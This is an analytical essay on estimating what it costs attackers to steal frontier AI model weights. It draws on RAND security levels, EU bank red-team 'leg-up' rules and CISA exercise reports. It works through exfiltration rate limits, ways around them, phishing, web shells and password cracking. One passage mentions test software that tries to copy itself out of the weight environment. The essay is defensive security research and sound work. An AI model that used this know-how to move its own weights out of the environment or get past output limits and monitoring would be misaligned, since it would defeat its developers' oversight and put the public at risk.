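At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside red team and expects it to include people from groups that look for serious software flaws, such as Google's Project Zero. The team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and employee credentials for testing insider threats. It can also get any other access or information that would let it test a different part of the system. A team stuck in one phase can therefore ask for what it needs to start the next, which makes a staged exercise possible. Tests of European banks provide similar help, called leg-ups,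 for the same purpose.

RAND reasons that a developer at SL3 has to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. They may be insiders, know of flaws that the software's maker has not discovered, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Giving the red team the source code substitutes for that study. The team can then skip much of the work that Sandia calls discovery, so its hours are a better estimate of the effort a recruited engineer would need than of the effort an outsider would need.

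An SL3 system should also have two independent security layers, each of which the security team believes would hold even if an attacker had completely defeated the other. Reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system's security. Testing one layer alone also requires granting the red team access past the other. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

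The rule is stricter than an estimate of the attacker's total effort. Suppose one layer takes 100 skilled hours to beat and the other takes 300. A thief needs 400 hours to get through both, but the system fails its review once the red team beats the first layer, after 100 hours. This strictness is useful because the layers may be less independent than the developer believes. If an attacker had a 10% chance of beating each of four independent layers, the chance of beating them all would be 1 in 10,000. But if one administrator can switch off all four, the attacker's chance is at least as high as the chance of recruiting that administrator. Testing each layer separately might show that an administrator can disable it, but somebody would still have to notice that the same administrator can disable all four.

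At SL4, a team starts on the server or in the secure environment that holds the weights, looks for ways to get information out, and closes any it finds. Software in the same environment also keeps trying to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet.

Starting the test this late in the attack makes it affordable. An OC3 operation with ten people working for six months takes about 1,200 person-days. If a tester costs $2,000 a day (an invented figure), imitating the whole operation would cost $2.4 million, more than the attacker's budget. Imitating an OC4 operation would take about 24,000 person-days and cost $48 million. A developer that wants evidence about attackers of this size therefore has to give its red team some of the access those attackers would have gained.

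RAND doesn't provide a method for estimating what each phase costs. It doesn't say how much "substantial funding" is or how long the exercise should last, and it doesn't ask the team to log its hours or the access it was given. A developer could easily add these records. Requests for access would be especially useful to log, because a request often means that the team has stopped trying to gain that access itself. The hours spent up to that point are then censored, meaning they give only a lower bound on the time the team would have needed.

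### Why the feasibility scores do not give a total

RAND scores each of the 38 vectors from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range of the chance of success, from up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. Someone might try to pick one vector for each phase and multiply their probabilities. For OC3, social engineering (tricking employees) and expanding illegitimate access both score 5, and finding a less secure copy of sensitive data scores 3 (40% to 60%). The product is between 26% and 60%, but it covers only three phases because the list has no separate vector for sending a large copy out of a connected network.

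Even for those three phases, the product would overstate the chance of stealing weights from a frontier developer with security better than SL1. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, which would be easier to attack. For vectors that defeat a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence.

Other features of the scores make the product too low. The experts' estimates include the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks that a vector depends on. The score for expanding illegitimate access therefore already includes the risk of never getting in, and multiplying it by the score for social engineering counts that risk twice. A staged exercise avoids this because the movement team starts with a foothold, so its success rate is conditional on entry and can be multiplied by the chance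 of entry. Real attackers can also try several vectors. An attacker with three independent options for a phase, each with a 40% chance of success, has a 78% chance that at least one works.

A class's scores may describe different attackers for different vectors, because RAND scored each vector for whichever member of the class was most capable of that attack. For example, OC3 has a 4 both for bribery and for finding and exploiting individual unknown flaws, but the attackers who are best at one may be incapable of the other.

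A more basic problem for estimating costs is that the experts' scores combine whether an attacker could carry out an attack with whether it would choose to, given the cost and the risk. A military takeover of a data centre scores only 2 for OC5, yet RAND comments that seizing a facility is not too difficult for organisations with military forces, and that the real obstacles are enormous cost and probable retaliation. A score of 2 could therefore mean that an attack is difficult or that it is easy but too expensive, so nobody can work out a price from it.

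The wide bands add to the uncertainty, since the product for four phases that each scored 3 could be anywhere from 2.6% to 13%. The experts disagreed most about physical attacks, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. Several of these areas include ways to use a recruited employee or a supplier's account in place of the entry phase.

The scores were still adequate for RAND's purpose. A score above 1 meant that the corresponding security level needed a defence against that vector, and a coarse rating is good enough for that decision. RAND did not try to assess how attackers would chain the vectors.

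### The minimum time for transfer out

For one phase, a developer can calculate a minimum time without running an exercise. Among RAND's suggestions for SL3 is a secure environment where researchers can run any code they like on the weights, but which restricts how much data can leave. In one example, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month, and the developer limits the number of accounts with such a quota to 50. If S is the size of the model, f is the fraction of it that a thief needs, n is the number of accounts the thief controls, and q is the monthly quota, the transfer takes at least

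T = fS / (nq) months.

A thief who controls all 50 accounts can remove 50 GB a month, so a 1 TB model takes 20 months. If 100 GB is enough to be useful, the transfer takes two months.

RAND gives two reasons for assuming that a thief needs to take less data than the full model. Models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. Many models also use a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the model process each input, so perhaps 25% of the weights would be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original weights take 16 bits each, the two reductions shrink 1 TB to 62.5 GB, which 50 accounts could take out in about 38 days. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size, and preferably less.

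RAND's other example limits produce very different minimum times for the same model:

| Limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One server output limited to 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month (SL3) | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 20 months | 2 months |
| All network connections limited to 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
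| 50 GB a month from an isolated network (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |

The quota for researchers conflicts with another RAND suggestion for the same environment, to keep total output below 1% of the weights a year. For a 1 TB model, that limit is 10 GB a year, but the quota would let a single researcher take out 12 GB and 50 researchers take out 600 GB. To stay within 1%, the 50 accounts could have only about 17 MB each a month. A developer should therefore choose the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

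SL5 combines its limit with human review, so it is stricter than it appears next to SL4 in the table. Several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, such transfers should be rare, and the storage devices used for them may hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

These are minimum calendar times, and the cost to the thief depends on what else it has to do while it waits. Suppose the thief pays two operators $15,000 a month each to keep the stolen accounts working. The transfer then costs $60,000 if it takes two months and $600,000 if it takes 20, so in this example the assumption about how much of the model is useful changes the cost by a factor of ten. If the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing in any given month, the thief has an 81% chance of going unnoticed for two months and a 12% chance of going unnoticed for 20. A thief caught halfway keeps what it has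 already copied, but the copy becomes less useful if the developer retrains or replaces the model.

The formula also assumes that the thief uses every account's full quota. A thief who took only a tenth of each quota, to avoid standing out from ordinary researchers, would need ten times as long.

The minimum applies only if the thief has to go through the limit, and there are several ways around it. At SL3, the limit covers only one of the three kinds of interface that RAND would allow. Researchers may instead use functions approved by the security team, or work directly with the weights in an isolated room, where security depends on nobody carrying out a storage device. Up to 20 people may be able to make full copies, with approval from several others. A thief could also find a forgotten copy on a less protected server, or defeat the software that enforces the limit. SL4 addresses some of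 these problems by applying the limit to every network connection and enforcing it in hardware, for example with cables that have limited capacity.

A limit sized for the weights also does not protect anything much smaller, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember. In a later report, RAND applies the same five-level approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, and finds them much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A thief can also query the model through its public interface and train an imitation on the answers, without copying the weights.

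The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some thought the limits were very effective and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Staged exercises could provide evidence on effectiveness. A red team with 12 weeks cannot wait 20 months for a transfer to finish, and it would learn little by waiting because the formula already gives the time. It should spend the 12 weeks looking for a way around the limit, perhaps using a harmless file in place of the weights. If it finds one in 60 hours, those hours replace the calculated minimum. If it finds none, the developer can report the calculated time and how much effort the team put into the search.

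### Later standards and proposals for oversight

RAND's 2024 report cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, both from 2023, as examples of company policies that tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. It notes that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, and offers its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

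Others have since worked on specifying the highest level, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project at the Institute for Security and Technology with working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Its main products include a draft technical standard and a roadmap for reaching SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) argues that developers need standards for AI data centres that are specific to their use, interfere as little as possible with productive work, and can be updated. Phase costs need updating too, because if a developer changes how researchers reach the checkpoint store, an earlier measurement of store access no longer describes the system a thief would face.

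A data centre that seldom changes would avoid much of this problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models. They would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, along with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. In 2024, RAND said SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now thinks developers could build these facilities with proven technology. The restrictions make the facilities unsuitable for most uses, and they would not protect copies of the weights in training or research systems. Those copies might then be the cheapest to steal.

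Governments might also require tests. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven security compliance regimes in US industries such as nuclear power and health care, and outlined three that could apply to AI developers. The strictest would legally require developers of high-risk models to meet standards, and the government would check compliance through inspections, audits and its own penetration tests. The other two, a federal procurement scheme and an industry certification scheme, would rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by third parties. Even without a compliance regime, the government could give developers more access to its penetration testing programmes.

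A compliance test usually has to show whether the developer meets a requirement, and that result is hard to turn into a cost. "No successful theft" could mean that a team with an ordinary employee's login failed to reach the checkpoint store in two weeks, or that a team on the weight server failed to find a way out in six months. To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know the starting point, the access granted along the way, the hours spent and the outcome of each phase.

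RAND's benchmarks do not require developers to publish the results of these tests. At SL4, the benchmarks treat important details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, which gives developers a reason not to publish. A list of costs by phase would show a thief which phase was the weakest. But RAND also wants outsiders to understand how much security a company's measures actually provide, especially when a theft could harm the public. A developer could satisfy both aims by giving the full record to a regulator or a trusted assessor and publishing only where each test started, how long it lasted and which phases it covered.

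## Granted access in regulated tests of banks

Banks in the European Union already run staged exercises under written rules, which deal with granted access in more detail than RAND's guidance does. The exercises are based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers more than 20,000 financial firms, according to *DORA and TLPT testing* (2026), a lecture by Buuri, a Bank of Finland official. Only firms that the authorities identify as significant have to undergo threat-led penetration testing, which is DORA's term for a covert red-team exercise on live systems.

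These firms must normally run a test at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed requirements, and the ECB's TIBER-EU framework explains how to meet them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks that the ECB supervises, states that only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding. A whole test takes 12 to 18 months, according to Buuri. Each attack scenario has "flags", the targets that the red team tries to reach. If the team runs the minimum of three scenarios one after another in the minimum 12 weeks of active testing, each scenario gets four weeks.

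### Leg-ups planned in advance

The European Commission defines a leg-up as help or information that the control team gives the testers when they cannot advance on their own and "no other reasonable alternative exists". A leg-up is acceptable when the testers have too little time or money, or when the bank has kept them out, which the ECB expects to happen to some teams.

Before active testing starts, the red team writes a test plan that divides the time for each scenario into "in", "through" and "out" phases. For each attack path, the plan must list possible leg-ups and the deadlines for providing them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also calls for details of who will grant each one and how. The control team and the test managers, who oversee the test for the authority, both approve the plan. They must also approve any leg-up added later.

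An AI developer could write a similar schedule for weight theft, using a harmless encrypted file in place of the weights. The dates here are invented:

| Milestone | Deadline | Leg-up if the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold in the network | End of week 3 | Laptop and login of an ordinary employee |
| Account with permission to reach the checkpoint store | End of week 7 | Such an account |
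| Readable copy of the test file | End of week 10 | Decryption key for the file |

Under TIBER-EU, the control team should provide the planned leg-up when a deadline passes, if the testers need it. A deadline fixed before the test makes the result easier to use in a cost estimate, because the date does not depend on how the work is going. If the testers request a leg-up because they are stuck, its timing depends on their progress, and it cuts short the hardest cases first. The European rules allow both kinds of leg-up.

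The phases may also happen out of order. Buuri says that red teams commonly start from access the bank provides, because noisy attempts to break in could expose the whole project. This keeps the test secret, but it also means that no phishing campaign has alerted the defenders before the later phases, so the measured costs may be too low.

### Reasons, types and limits

Norway's central bank has written a separate guide to leg-ups for the Norwegian version of TIBER. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) gives three reasons for granting one:

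- Time: a real attacker can keep going for longer than the test lasts.
- Resources: a real attacker may have more money, or be able to get whatever the attack requires.
- Ethical limits: a real attacker can use a harmful pretext for phishing, or set off a fire alarm to empty a building.

Leg-ups also come in three types. The first is information, such as the name of a security product or the addresses of the target systems. The second is access, such as a laptop, an ordinary account or a privileged one. The third is assistance with a task the testers cannot easily do themselves, such as plugging a device into the network. Norges Bank prefers information to access because information helps the red team less. The security firm mnemonic puts assistance between the two.

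The reason for a leg-up affects how to interpret its cost record. If the team ran out of time, more hours might have been enough. If it lacked resources, the missing item may have a price. But a team that stopped for ethical reasons never tried the attacker's method, so its hours don't set a minimum for what that method would cost. For example, a cruel phishing message might work on the first day, even if a red team spent a month sending polite ones without success.

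Norges Bank's main condition for activating a leg-up is that the tested bank should learn more from the test as a result. Individual leg-ups have their own conditions. For example, the control team may supply the addresses of target systems if the testers have tried to find them and judged that the search would take too long to be worthwhile, and if it is fair to assume that they would have succeeded with enough time. The red team's report and the test summary must both record every leg-up.

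The control team may not switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect the bank's real defences. It also may not give the testers a final target, since nothing would be left to learn from that scenario. It can give them an intermediate target, such as a set of credentials. The testers may access critical privileged accounts only if someone who knows the system well can guide them and prevent damage to the business.

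In a test of weight theft, these rules would let the control team provide an account with permission to reach the checkpoint store, but not a readable copy of the weights. The rules are also compatible with RAND's requirement to test each independent security layer separately. The developer can place the red team past a layer without turning that layer off, so it still monitors and blocks everyone else.

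### What a click and a password replace

In one of Norges Bank's examples, a member of the control team plays the employee who falls for a phishing message. This "accomplice clicker" knowingly runs the red team's program on a machine inside the network. The testers can ask for this only if repeated phishing has failed because employees did not cooperate, not because a technical defence blocked the program. The click therefore saves the testers from sending more messages, improving their pretexts and waiting for an employee to fall for one. They still have to write a working program, and the machine's defences could still stop it from giving them a foothold.

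Using an accomplice may save the attacker little labour but greatly reduce the risk that someone alerts the security staff. Suppose each recipient of a message independently has a 2% chance of running the attacker's program and a 1% chance of reporting the message. With 50 messages, the chance that somebody runs the program is 64%, and with 150 it is 95%. The extra 100 messages might take only a few hours to prepare, but with 150 messages there is also a 78% chance that at least one person reports the attack.

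Norges Bank's other example concerns a password hash, a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores in place of the original. An attacker who steals a hash cannot read the password from it, but can test guesses against it. If the red team has obtained a hash and failed to crack it, the control team may supply the password if it thinks an attacker with enough time and computing power could have found it. This leg-up replaces only the computing time, because the red team has already reached the machine and extracted the hash.

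The control team can estimate this cost because it knows how long and complex the password is. If there are N equally likely passwords, and a rented computer costs h per hour and tests r guesses per hour, the expected cost is about

hN / (2r).

With 10¹⁴ possible passwords, a billion guesses per second and a rent of $10 an hour (all invented figures), the search takes 14 hours on average and costs about $140. Two more random characters from a set of 70 would multiply the cost by 4,900, to about $680,000. If a log records only "password supplied", the cost of finding that password could therefore be almost any amount. For a password that a person chose, the formula usually overestimates the cost, because people tend to choose passwords that are easier to guess than random ones.

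### A web shell installed by the control team

mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* describes a harder case from a recent test. The attackers that the red team was imitating usually break into a web server and install a web shell, a small program that lets them control the server remotely. The tested organisation had only a few relevant servers on the internet, and after weeks of attempts the team had found no usable weakness in them. The control team first gave it information about file locations on the servers, which led nowhere. The testers then asked the control team to install a web shell for them, and the authority agreed. They wrote the program themselves, with abilities similar to those of state-backed groups, and used it to complete the whole scenario.

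mnemonic calls this about as far as it is willing to go. It justified the request by pointing to threat intelligence and earlier incidents in which attackers of this calibre had installed web shells. Such attackers also have more time. By mnemonic's estimate, an advanced attacker can spend between six months and two years on an operation, while a red team has four to six weeks per scenario.

The firm argues that this is not cheating, as some readers may think, because the test is meant to teach the organisation as much as possible rather than prove that the testers are world-class at finding unknown flaws. If the testers had spent the remaining weeks looking for an unlikely weakness, the organisation would have learned much less about whether it could detect and respond to an attacker on its web server.

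This is a good answer for a test meant to improve defences, but for a cost estimate the objection is partly right. Break-ins at other organisations do not show that an attacker could have broken into these servers, even in two years, and the team's failure is some evidence that it would have been difficult. The hours spent after the web shell was in place are still useful, because the testers had to keep their own program hidden and find their own way from the server to the target. The estimate should use those hours and list entry as unfinished.

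Another leg-up in the same test was much closer to a real attack. The testers controlled a server that certain highly privileged administrators used occasionally, but they did not have time to wait for one of them to log in. The control team asked another administrator with the same permissions to log in, and the testers stole that person's login token, which let them act as the administrator elsewhere in the network. mnemonic preferred this to receiving a password because the theft left traces that the defenders could detect. The leg-up replaced only the wait, which the organisation could estimate from its login records. If an administrator used the server every three weeks, an attacker arriving at a random time would wait a week and a half on average and do very little work in the meantime.

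### Three ways to price a leg-up

The most direct way to estimate the effort that a leg-up saves is to count the effort that the testers spent on the blocked step before they received it. This is a lower bound on what the same team would have needed using the same methods, but it can be a very weak one. mnemonic's condition for granting the web shell was two weeks of unsuccessful external testing. Even if entry took one week on average, with an equal chance of success at every moment, 14% of teams would still not have got in after two weeks.

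The bound may also reflect the rules of the test more than the strength of the defences. mnemonic requires a full week of unsuccessful searching before a team receives information about target systems. If every test used this threshold, the records would show every blocked search as about one week, whether it needed another day or another year. If the team receives access at the start, as in an assumed breach, the bound is zero. A team that refuses help for longer produces a higher bound but leaves less time for the later phases. Buuri lists holding out this way as a common mistake by red teams that treat the project as a test of their own skill.

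The bound doesn't apply to every attacker, either. A more skilled attacker might have needed less time, and one who bribed an employee might have avoided the step altogether. If the team tried several routes before asking for help, the hours should also be counted separately for each route, for example as 60 hours for phishing and 90 for web servers rather than 150 for either.

A second way is to ask the testers how much more effort they would have needed, since they know the system and how far the work had progressed better than anyone else outside the bank. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) already invites them to describe what they could have done with more time and resources, and how sophisticated an attacker would need to be to carry out the attack.

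However, their estimates are likely to be too low. To get a leg-up, the testers have to argue that a real attacker could reasonably have gained the same access, so they have a reason to understate the difficulty. Hindsight may add to the error. For instance, mnemonic concluded afterwards that its team could have gathered most of the information it had requested about one target. That may well be true, but an estimate written before the information arrived would be stronger evidence.

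The testers should also give the chance that the step was impossible. Suppose they expect to need another 100 hours but think there is a 20% chance that the server has no weakness they could use. If an attacker who finds nothing in that time would switch to a route that takes 400 hours, the expected remaining effort is 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 180 hours.

The third way is to look up the price of equivalent access. This works well for rented computing power, and criminals also sell access to company networks. Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale*, a study of six months of activity on three criminal forums, found that entry was very cheap. But these prices cover only companies that the sellers had managed to break into. More than 70% of the listings also included user privileges, so the price may already cover some of the work of movement, and adding it to the full cost of movement could count that work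 twice.

Sophos allows four weeks for an intelligence-led red-team exercise and two weeks for the assumed-breach version, which skips entry. The two-week difference doesn't measure how long entry takes, because these are standard package lengths and a particular client might be much easier or harder to enter.

The three methods can give very different costs for the same leg-up. Suppose the testers spent 120 hours on a web server before they were given a web shell, and estimated that they needed another 100 to 500 hours. At $150 an hour, the time already spent puts the cost above $18,000, and the testers' estimate puts it between $33,000 and $93,000. If access to a similar company sells for $4,000, the testers could still be right, since that company may have been easier to enter. But if someone were selling equally good access to this company for $4,000, that would be the cost of entry, because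 an attacker could buy it.

The tested company may have records that are better than any of these methods. For the leg-ups described so far, I would suggest these starting points:

| Leg-up | Effort it replaces | Useful evidence for the price |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of target systems | Searching the network | Hours spent and the testers' earlier estimate |
| Accomplice's click | More phishing, with the risk of an alarm | Click and report rates from the company's phishing drills |
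| Supplied password | Computing time | Rental price and the password's length |
| Administrator's login | Waiting | Login records for that server |
| Web shell | Finding and using a weakness in the server | Hours spent, as a minimum, and the testers' estimate |

### Accounts created for the test

A granted account can also change the cost of the phases that follow it. Norges Bank warns that control teams sometimes create accounts in the testers' real names. Defenders can find out with a brief internet search that people with those names work in IT security, and may then suspect a test and watch the accounts closely. Shipping a laptop to the red team's business address carries the same risk.

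An account can also look odd because it belongs to the wrong groups or has permissions that do not fit its supposed owner's job. The defenders might investigate it, or they might assume it is an ordinary testing account and watch it less closely than usual. Norges Bank points out that the second reaction gives the testers an advantage that could distort the results.

How defenders treat the account can change a cost estimate substantially. In the earlier worked example, movement has an 80% chance of success and an expected cost of $100,000 if the attacker can retry. If close scrutiny of the account halved that chance, the expected cost would be $200,000. If the defenders ignored the account and the chance rose to 95%, the expected cost would be about $84,000. Neither figure would estimate the cost to a thief using a real employee's account.

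These errors can spread to other parts of the test. If several accounts have the same applicant, creation date and group memberships, defenders who identify one as fake can search for the others. One careless batch of accounts could therefore inflate the estimated costs of several phases or scenarios, and these errors would not cancel out when the costs are added.

Norges Bank recommends setting up a test account through the normal process for a new employee, with a suitable department and manager. If the test needs several accounts, it recommends using different applicants and dates. The control team can also reactivate the account of someone who left very recently, which would have a more natural history, although activity by a former employee might look suspicious.

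An AI developer may find it especially hard to create a convincing account with access to the checkpoint store. If only 12 people can read the store, a thirteenth account with no history will stand out even if its name looks ordinary. The staged administrator login avoids this problem because the testers steal access to a real account that somebody is using.

### What a cost estimate would need from the records

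TIBER-EU tests are meant to show a bank its strengths and weaknesses, and they do not end in a pass or fail. The required reports cover the flags reached and missed, the attack paths that worked and failed, and the leg-ups granted, but they do not have to include labour hours or spending. The ECB also wants the red team to log all its actions. If the logs are timestamped, an analyst could work out how much calendar time each phase took, but not how many people worked on it or how long they spent building tools.

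Calendar time can also be misleading because it includes time the control team spends arranging access, which a thief would not have to wait for. Accounts and login devices can take weeks to arrange, according to mnemonic, and Buuri says that banks' strict rules for accounts and system changes often make access leg-ups hard to deliver.

The defenders may also have known about part of the test. If they discover the red team and the test cannot otherwise continue, the European Commission allows testers and defenders to work together as a last resort, which practitioners call purple teaming. Days spent this way still count towards the 12-week minimum. Buuri describes a common arrangement in which the testers continue their plan and the defenders only record what they detect. Hours from this period are therefore weak evidence of the effort needed to evade defenders who would try to stop the attack.

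A bank or an AI developer could make the same test much more useful for costing by adding a few records:

- Skilled hours for each phase and scenario, with tool-building listed separately.
- For each leg-up, the dates of the request and delivery, the hours already spent on that step, and the testers' written estimate of what remained.
- Leg-ups that the control team refused or the testers withdrew. mnemonic already tracks these.
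- What the defenders had noticed when each phase began, and any period in which they knew about the test.
- Differences between a granted account and a real employee's account.

The records should also show the order of the scenarios. mnemonic does not let its testers use a leg-up from one scenario in another, even if the second scenario needs identical help. This stops access granted in one scenario from making later ones look easier, but the testers still know what they learned about the network. If they need 80 hours for movement in the first scenario and 30 in the third, 80 hours is probably closer to what a newcomer would need.

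## Attacks on live networks by a US government red team

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published accounts of how the phases of its red-team exercises fitted together on real networks. Its red team usually starts outside the network and works inwards, so each phase begins where the last one ended. CISA (2023), AA23-059A, describes a 2022 test of a large critical infrastructure operator. CISA (2024), AA24-193A, describes a 2023 test, called SILENTSHIELD, of a federal civilian organisation. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA published in November 2024 as AA24-326A, describes a test of another infrastructure operator.

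None of the targets was an AI developer. The closest equivalent to a checkpoint store in these tests is what CISA calls a sensitive business system, which the organisation's trusted agents (its control team) choose as a target. Both infrastructure operators had asked for their tests, and all three organisations worked with CISA on the published accounts, so their networks are not a random sample. The accounts give no prices, team sizes or labour hours. They are most useful for learning the order of events and what stopped the team.

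| | 2022 test | SILENTSHIELD, 2023 | Test published in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Large infrastructure operator with sites across the US | Large federal civilian organisation | Infrastructure operator |
| Length | Three months | About eight months, five of them covert | About three months |
| Starting point | Outside | Outside | Outside, then a web shell that someone else had left |
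| Phases finished | Entry; movement to workstations next to the sensitive systems | Entry by two routes; movement; access to the most sensitive systems | Entry; movement; access to some sensitive systems |
| Phases unfinished | Access to both sensitive systems | Crossing between two parts of the network on the first route | Reaching the network of industrial devices |
| What defenders noticed | Nothing in the covert part; 3 of 13 later events drew a reaction | Several tools and some odd traffic, but nobody uncovered the attack | Much of the activity on Linux after CISA reported the way in; little on Windows |
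| Phase timings | None | None | One week to several servers, two to the server that manages Windows logins |

### Out of time in 2022

The team found no service it could easily exploit among more than three million internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. It sent tailored messages to seven employees, and two ran its program. Once inside, the team read the company's directory of accounts and found several ordinary employees with administrator rights on an important server. It phished those employees too, and one ran the program. The team used that person's machine to take over the server, then the domain controller (which manages logins across a Windows network), and then machines at other sites.

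Entry and movement overlap here. The second round of phishing messages came from outside, but it counts as movement because the team already had a foothold. It also depended on the first round, because an outsider could not easily have known which employees had those rights. An assumed-breach exercise that provided a laptop but banned further phishing would have ruled out the route that worked.

Some defences made the attack harder without stopping the team. It collected password hashes for 610 service accounts, which are used by software rather than people, and cracked none of them. CISA notes that this slowed the team early on but does not say by how much. A company that logs only whether each phase succeeded would miss the delay its strong passwords caused.

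The trusted agents had asked the team to reach two sensitive systems. The team took full control of three workstations close to those systems but got into neither system. It had worked out a path to the first through an intermediate server, but the covert part of the test ended before it could try that path. One attempt to log in to the second failed for reasons the team never established. Another was blocked by multifactor authentication, which required a passcode as well as the password, and the covert part ended before the team could try a way around it.

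The three months include a later part in which the team set off 13 noisy events to provoke the defenders, and CISA does not say how long the covert part lasted. The company could therefore state only that entry and movement together took less than three months, and that this team would have needed longer than the covert part to reach either system.

Dated logs would let the company report the time spent on store access separately. If the covert part had lasted ten weeks and movement had ended after seven, the company could report seven weeks for entry and movement and more than three for store access. But the team divided those three weeks between two systems, so with an even split, the lower bound on the work for each would be a week and a half.

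The remaining work also has to be estimated differently for each system. For the first, the team could have listed the steps left and guessed the hours for each. CISA calls the plan "seemingly viable", but the team had used a similar connection in its attempt on the second system, which failed for unexplained reasons, so the estimate should allow for this plan failing too. For the second system, the team had not got past the passcode, so the company would have little basis for any figure beyond the lower bound.

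### Two footholds in SILENTSHIELD

The SILENTSHIELD team first broke in through a web server with a known flaw that the organisation had not fixed. From there, it eventually took control of the entire part of the network that ran Solaris, a server operating system. It could not cross into the Windows part because it had no Windows credentials. While still trying, it researched employees from public sources and phished several who regularly dealt with the public. One of them ran the team's program, which gave it access to a Windows workstation. The team then found a file of passwords left by a former employee and used them to help take control of the whole Windows domain, the set of machines and accounts that the organisation manages together.

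Suppose the work had taken these hours (the figures are invented):

| Work | Skilled hours |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the web server | 30 |
| Taking over the Solaris part | 120 |
| Trying to cross into Windows | 50 |
| Phishing | 40 |
| Moving through the Windows part | 160 |

The total is 400 hours, but a thief who wanted something on the Windows side would need only the 200 hours in the last two rows, because the phishing did not use the Solaris foothold. The first three rows belong to a different route, which was still unfinished after 200 hours. The 400-hour total applies to an attacker who starts with the web server, gets stuck and then turns to phishing. These are hours of labour, and the calendar time would be shorter because the team worked on both routes at once.

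If the phishing messages used names or documents from the Solaris servers, where the team did find personal data, some of the Solaris work would count towards both routes, making them harder to separate. A log of where the team got each piece of information can show whether this happened.

The cost of an attack also depends on where the target is kept. The Solaris foothold gave the team months of access to sensitive applications and databases. If the organisation had kept the target there, the estimate would exclude the cost of the phishing. An AI developer with copies of its weights in two parts of its network needs a separate estimate for each.

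After it had Windows credentials, the team confirmed that it could cross between the two parts without anyone noticing. In effect, credentials obtained on one route served as granted access on the other. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have continued from Solaris by guessing passwords for long enough, or by using credentials obtained elsewhere. The Solaris route would then take the 150 hours in the first two rows, plus the time or money needed to get a working Windows login and the labour of crossing.

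The hours for the Windows side might not apply to another organisation, because the team was lucky to find that file. Two of the accounts in it had broad administrator rights and passwords that nobody had changed for more than eight years.

The effort needed to break in changed during the test, so any estimate of it should include a date. About two weeks after the team got in, code for exploiting the web server's flaw appeared in a popular public toolkit, so a later attacker would have needed less skill. The organisation took more than two weeks to install the available fix, which would have stopped anyone new from using the flaw.

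The team also used the Windows domain to reach machines at a partner organisation. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such paths because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors' secrecy. A developer that rents computing from a cloud provider could have the same trouble getting permission to test a route through the provider, even though a thief would not ask for permission.

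### A web shell that nobody had planned

In the test published in November 2024, the team first sent tailored phishing messages to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team had not known about stopped both, so the phishing gave the team no foothold. Norges Bank allows an accomplice who agrees to click as a leg-up, but that would not have helped here. CISA gives no hours or dates for the attempt, so the amount of labour is unknown.

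The team then searched the operator's internet-facing systems and found a web shell on a Linux server, which turned the exercise into an unplanned assumed breach. The defenders had not known the web shell was there, and thought it was probably left over from a programme that invited outsiders to report security flaws.

The work saved by this head start is easier to estimate than the work saved by the web shell in mnemonic's bank test, where the testers had found no usable weakness. Here, the server had a known, unpatched flaw with public attack code, and CISA judged that the flaw and the web shell made entry easy. Without the web shell, a thief would probably have needed only a little more work. An analyst can therefore treat entry through the server as a completed step that took little effort, and list the failed phishing as a separate route.

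Within a week of entry, the team had moved to several Linux servers and secured lasting access to four. About two weeks after entry, it controlled a domain controller. Both periods are counted from the team's entry through the web shell, so they exclude the earlier phishing and the search that followed it. They also measure calendar time rather than hours of skilled work.

The later weeks are harder to use because the team immediately reported how it got in, which no thief would do. After an official notification, the defenders began hunting for intruders. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines. The team had to spend time rebuilding its access, which makes movement seem to take more effort than it would for an unannounced thief. Eventually the trusted agents and the team agreed that the defenders would watch without intervening,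 which makes the remaining work look easier. A log could separate these periods, which a single total for the three months would mix.

The weeks of resistance do help show how much progress an attacker loses after a failure, a question raised in the earlier worked example. Defenders who knew how the team first got in removed most of its access, but never forced it to start again from outside. The team was closer to an attacker who keeps its position and retries than to one who has to break in again.

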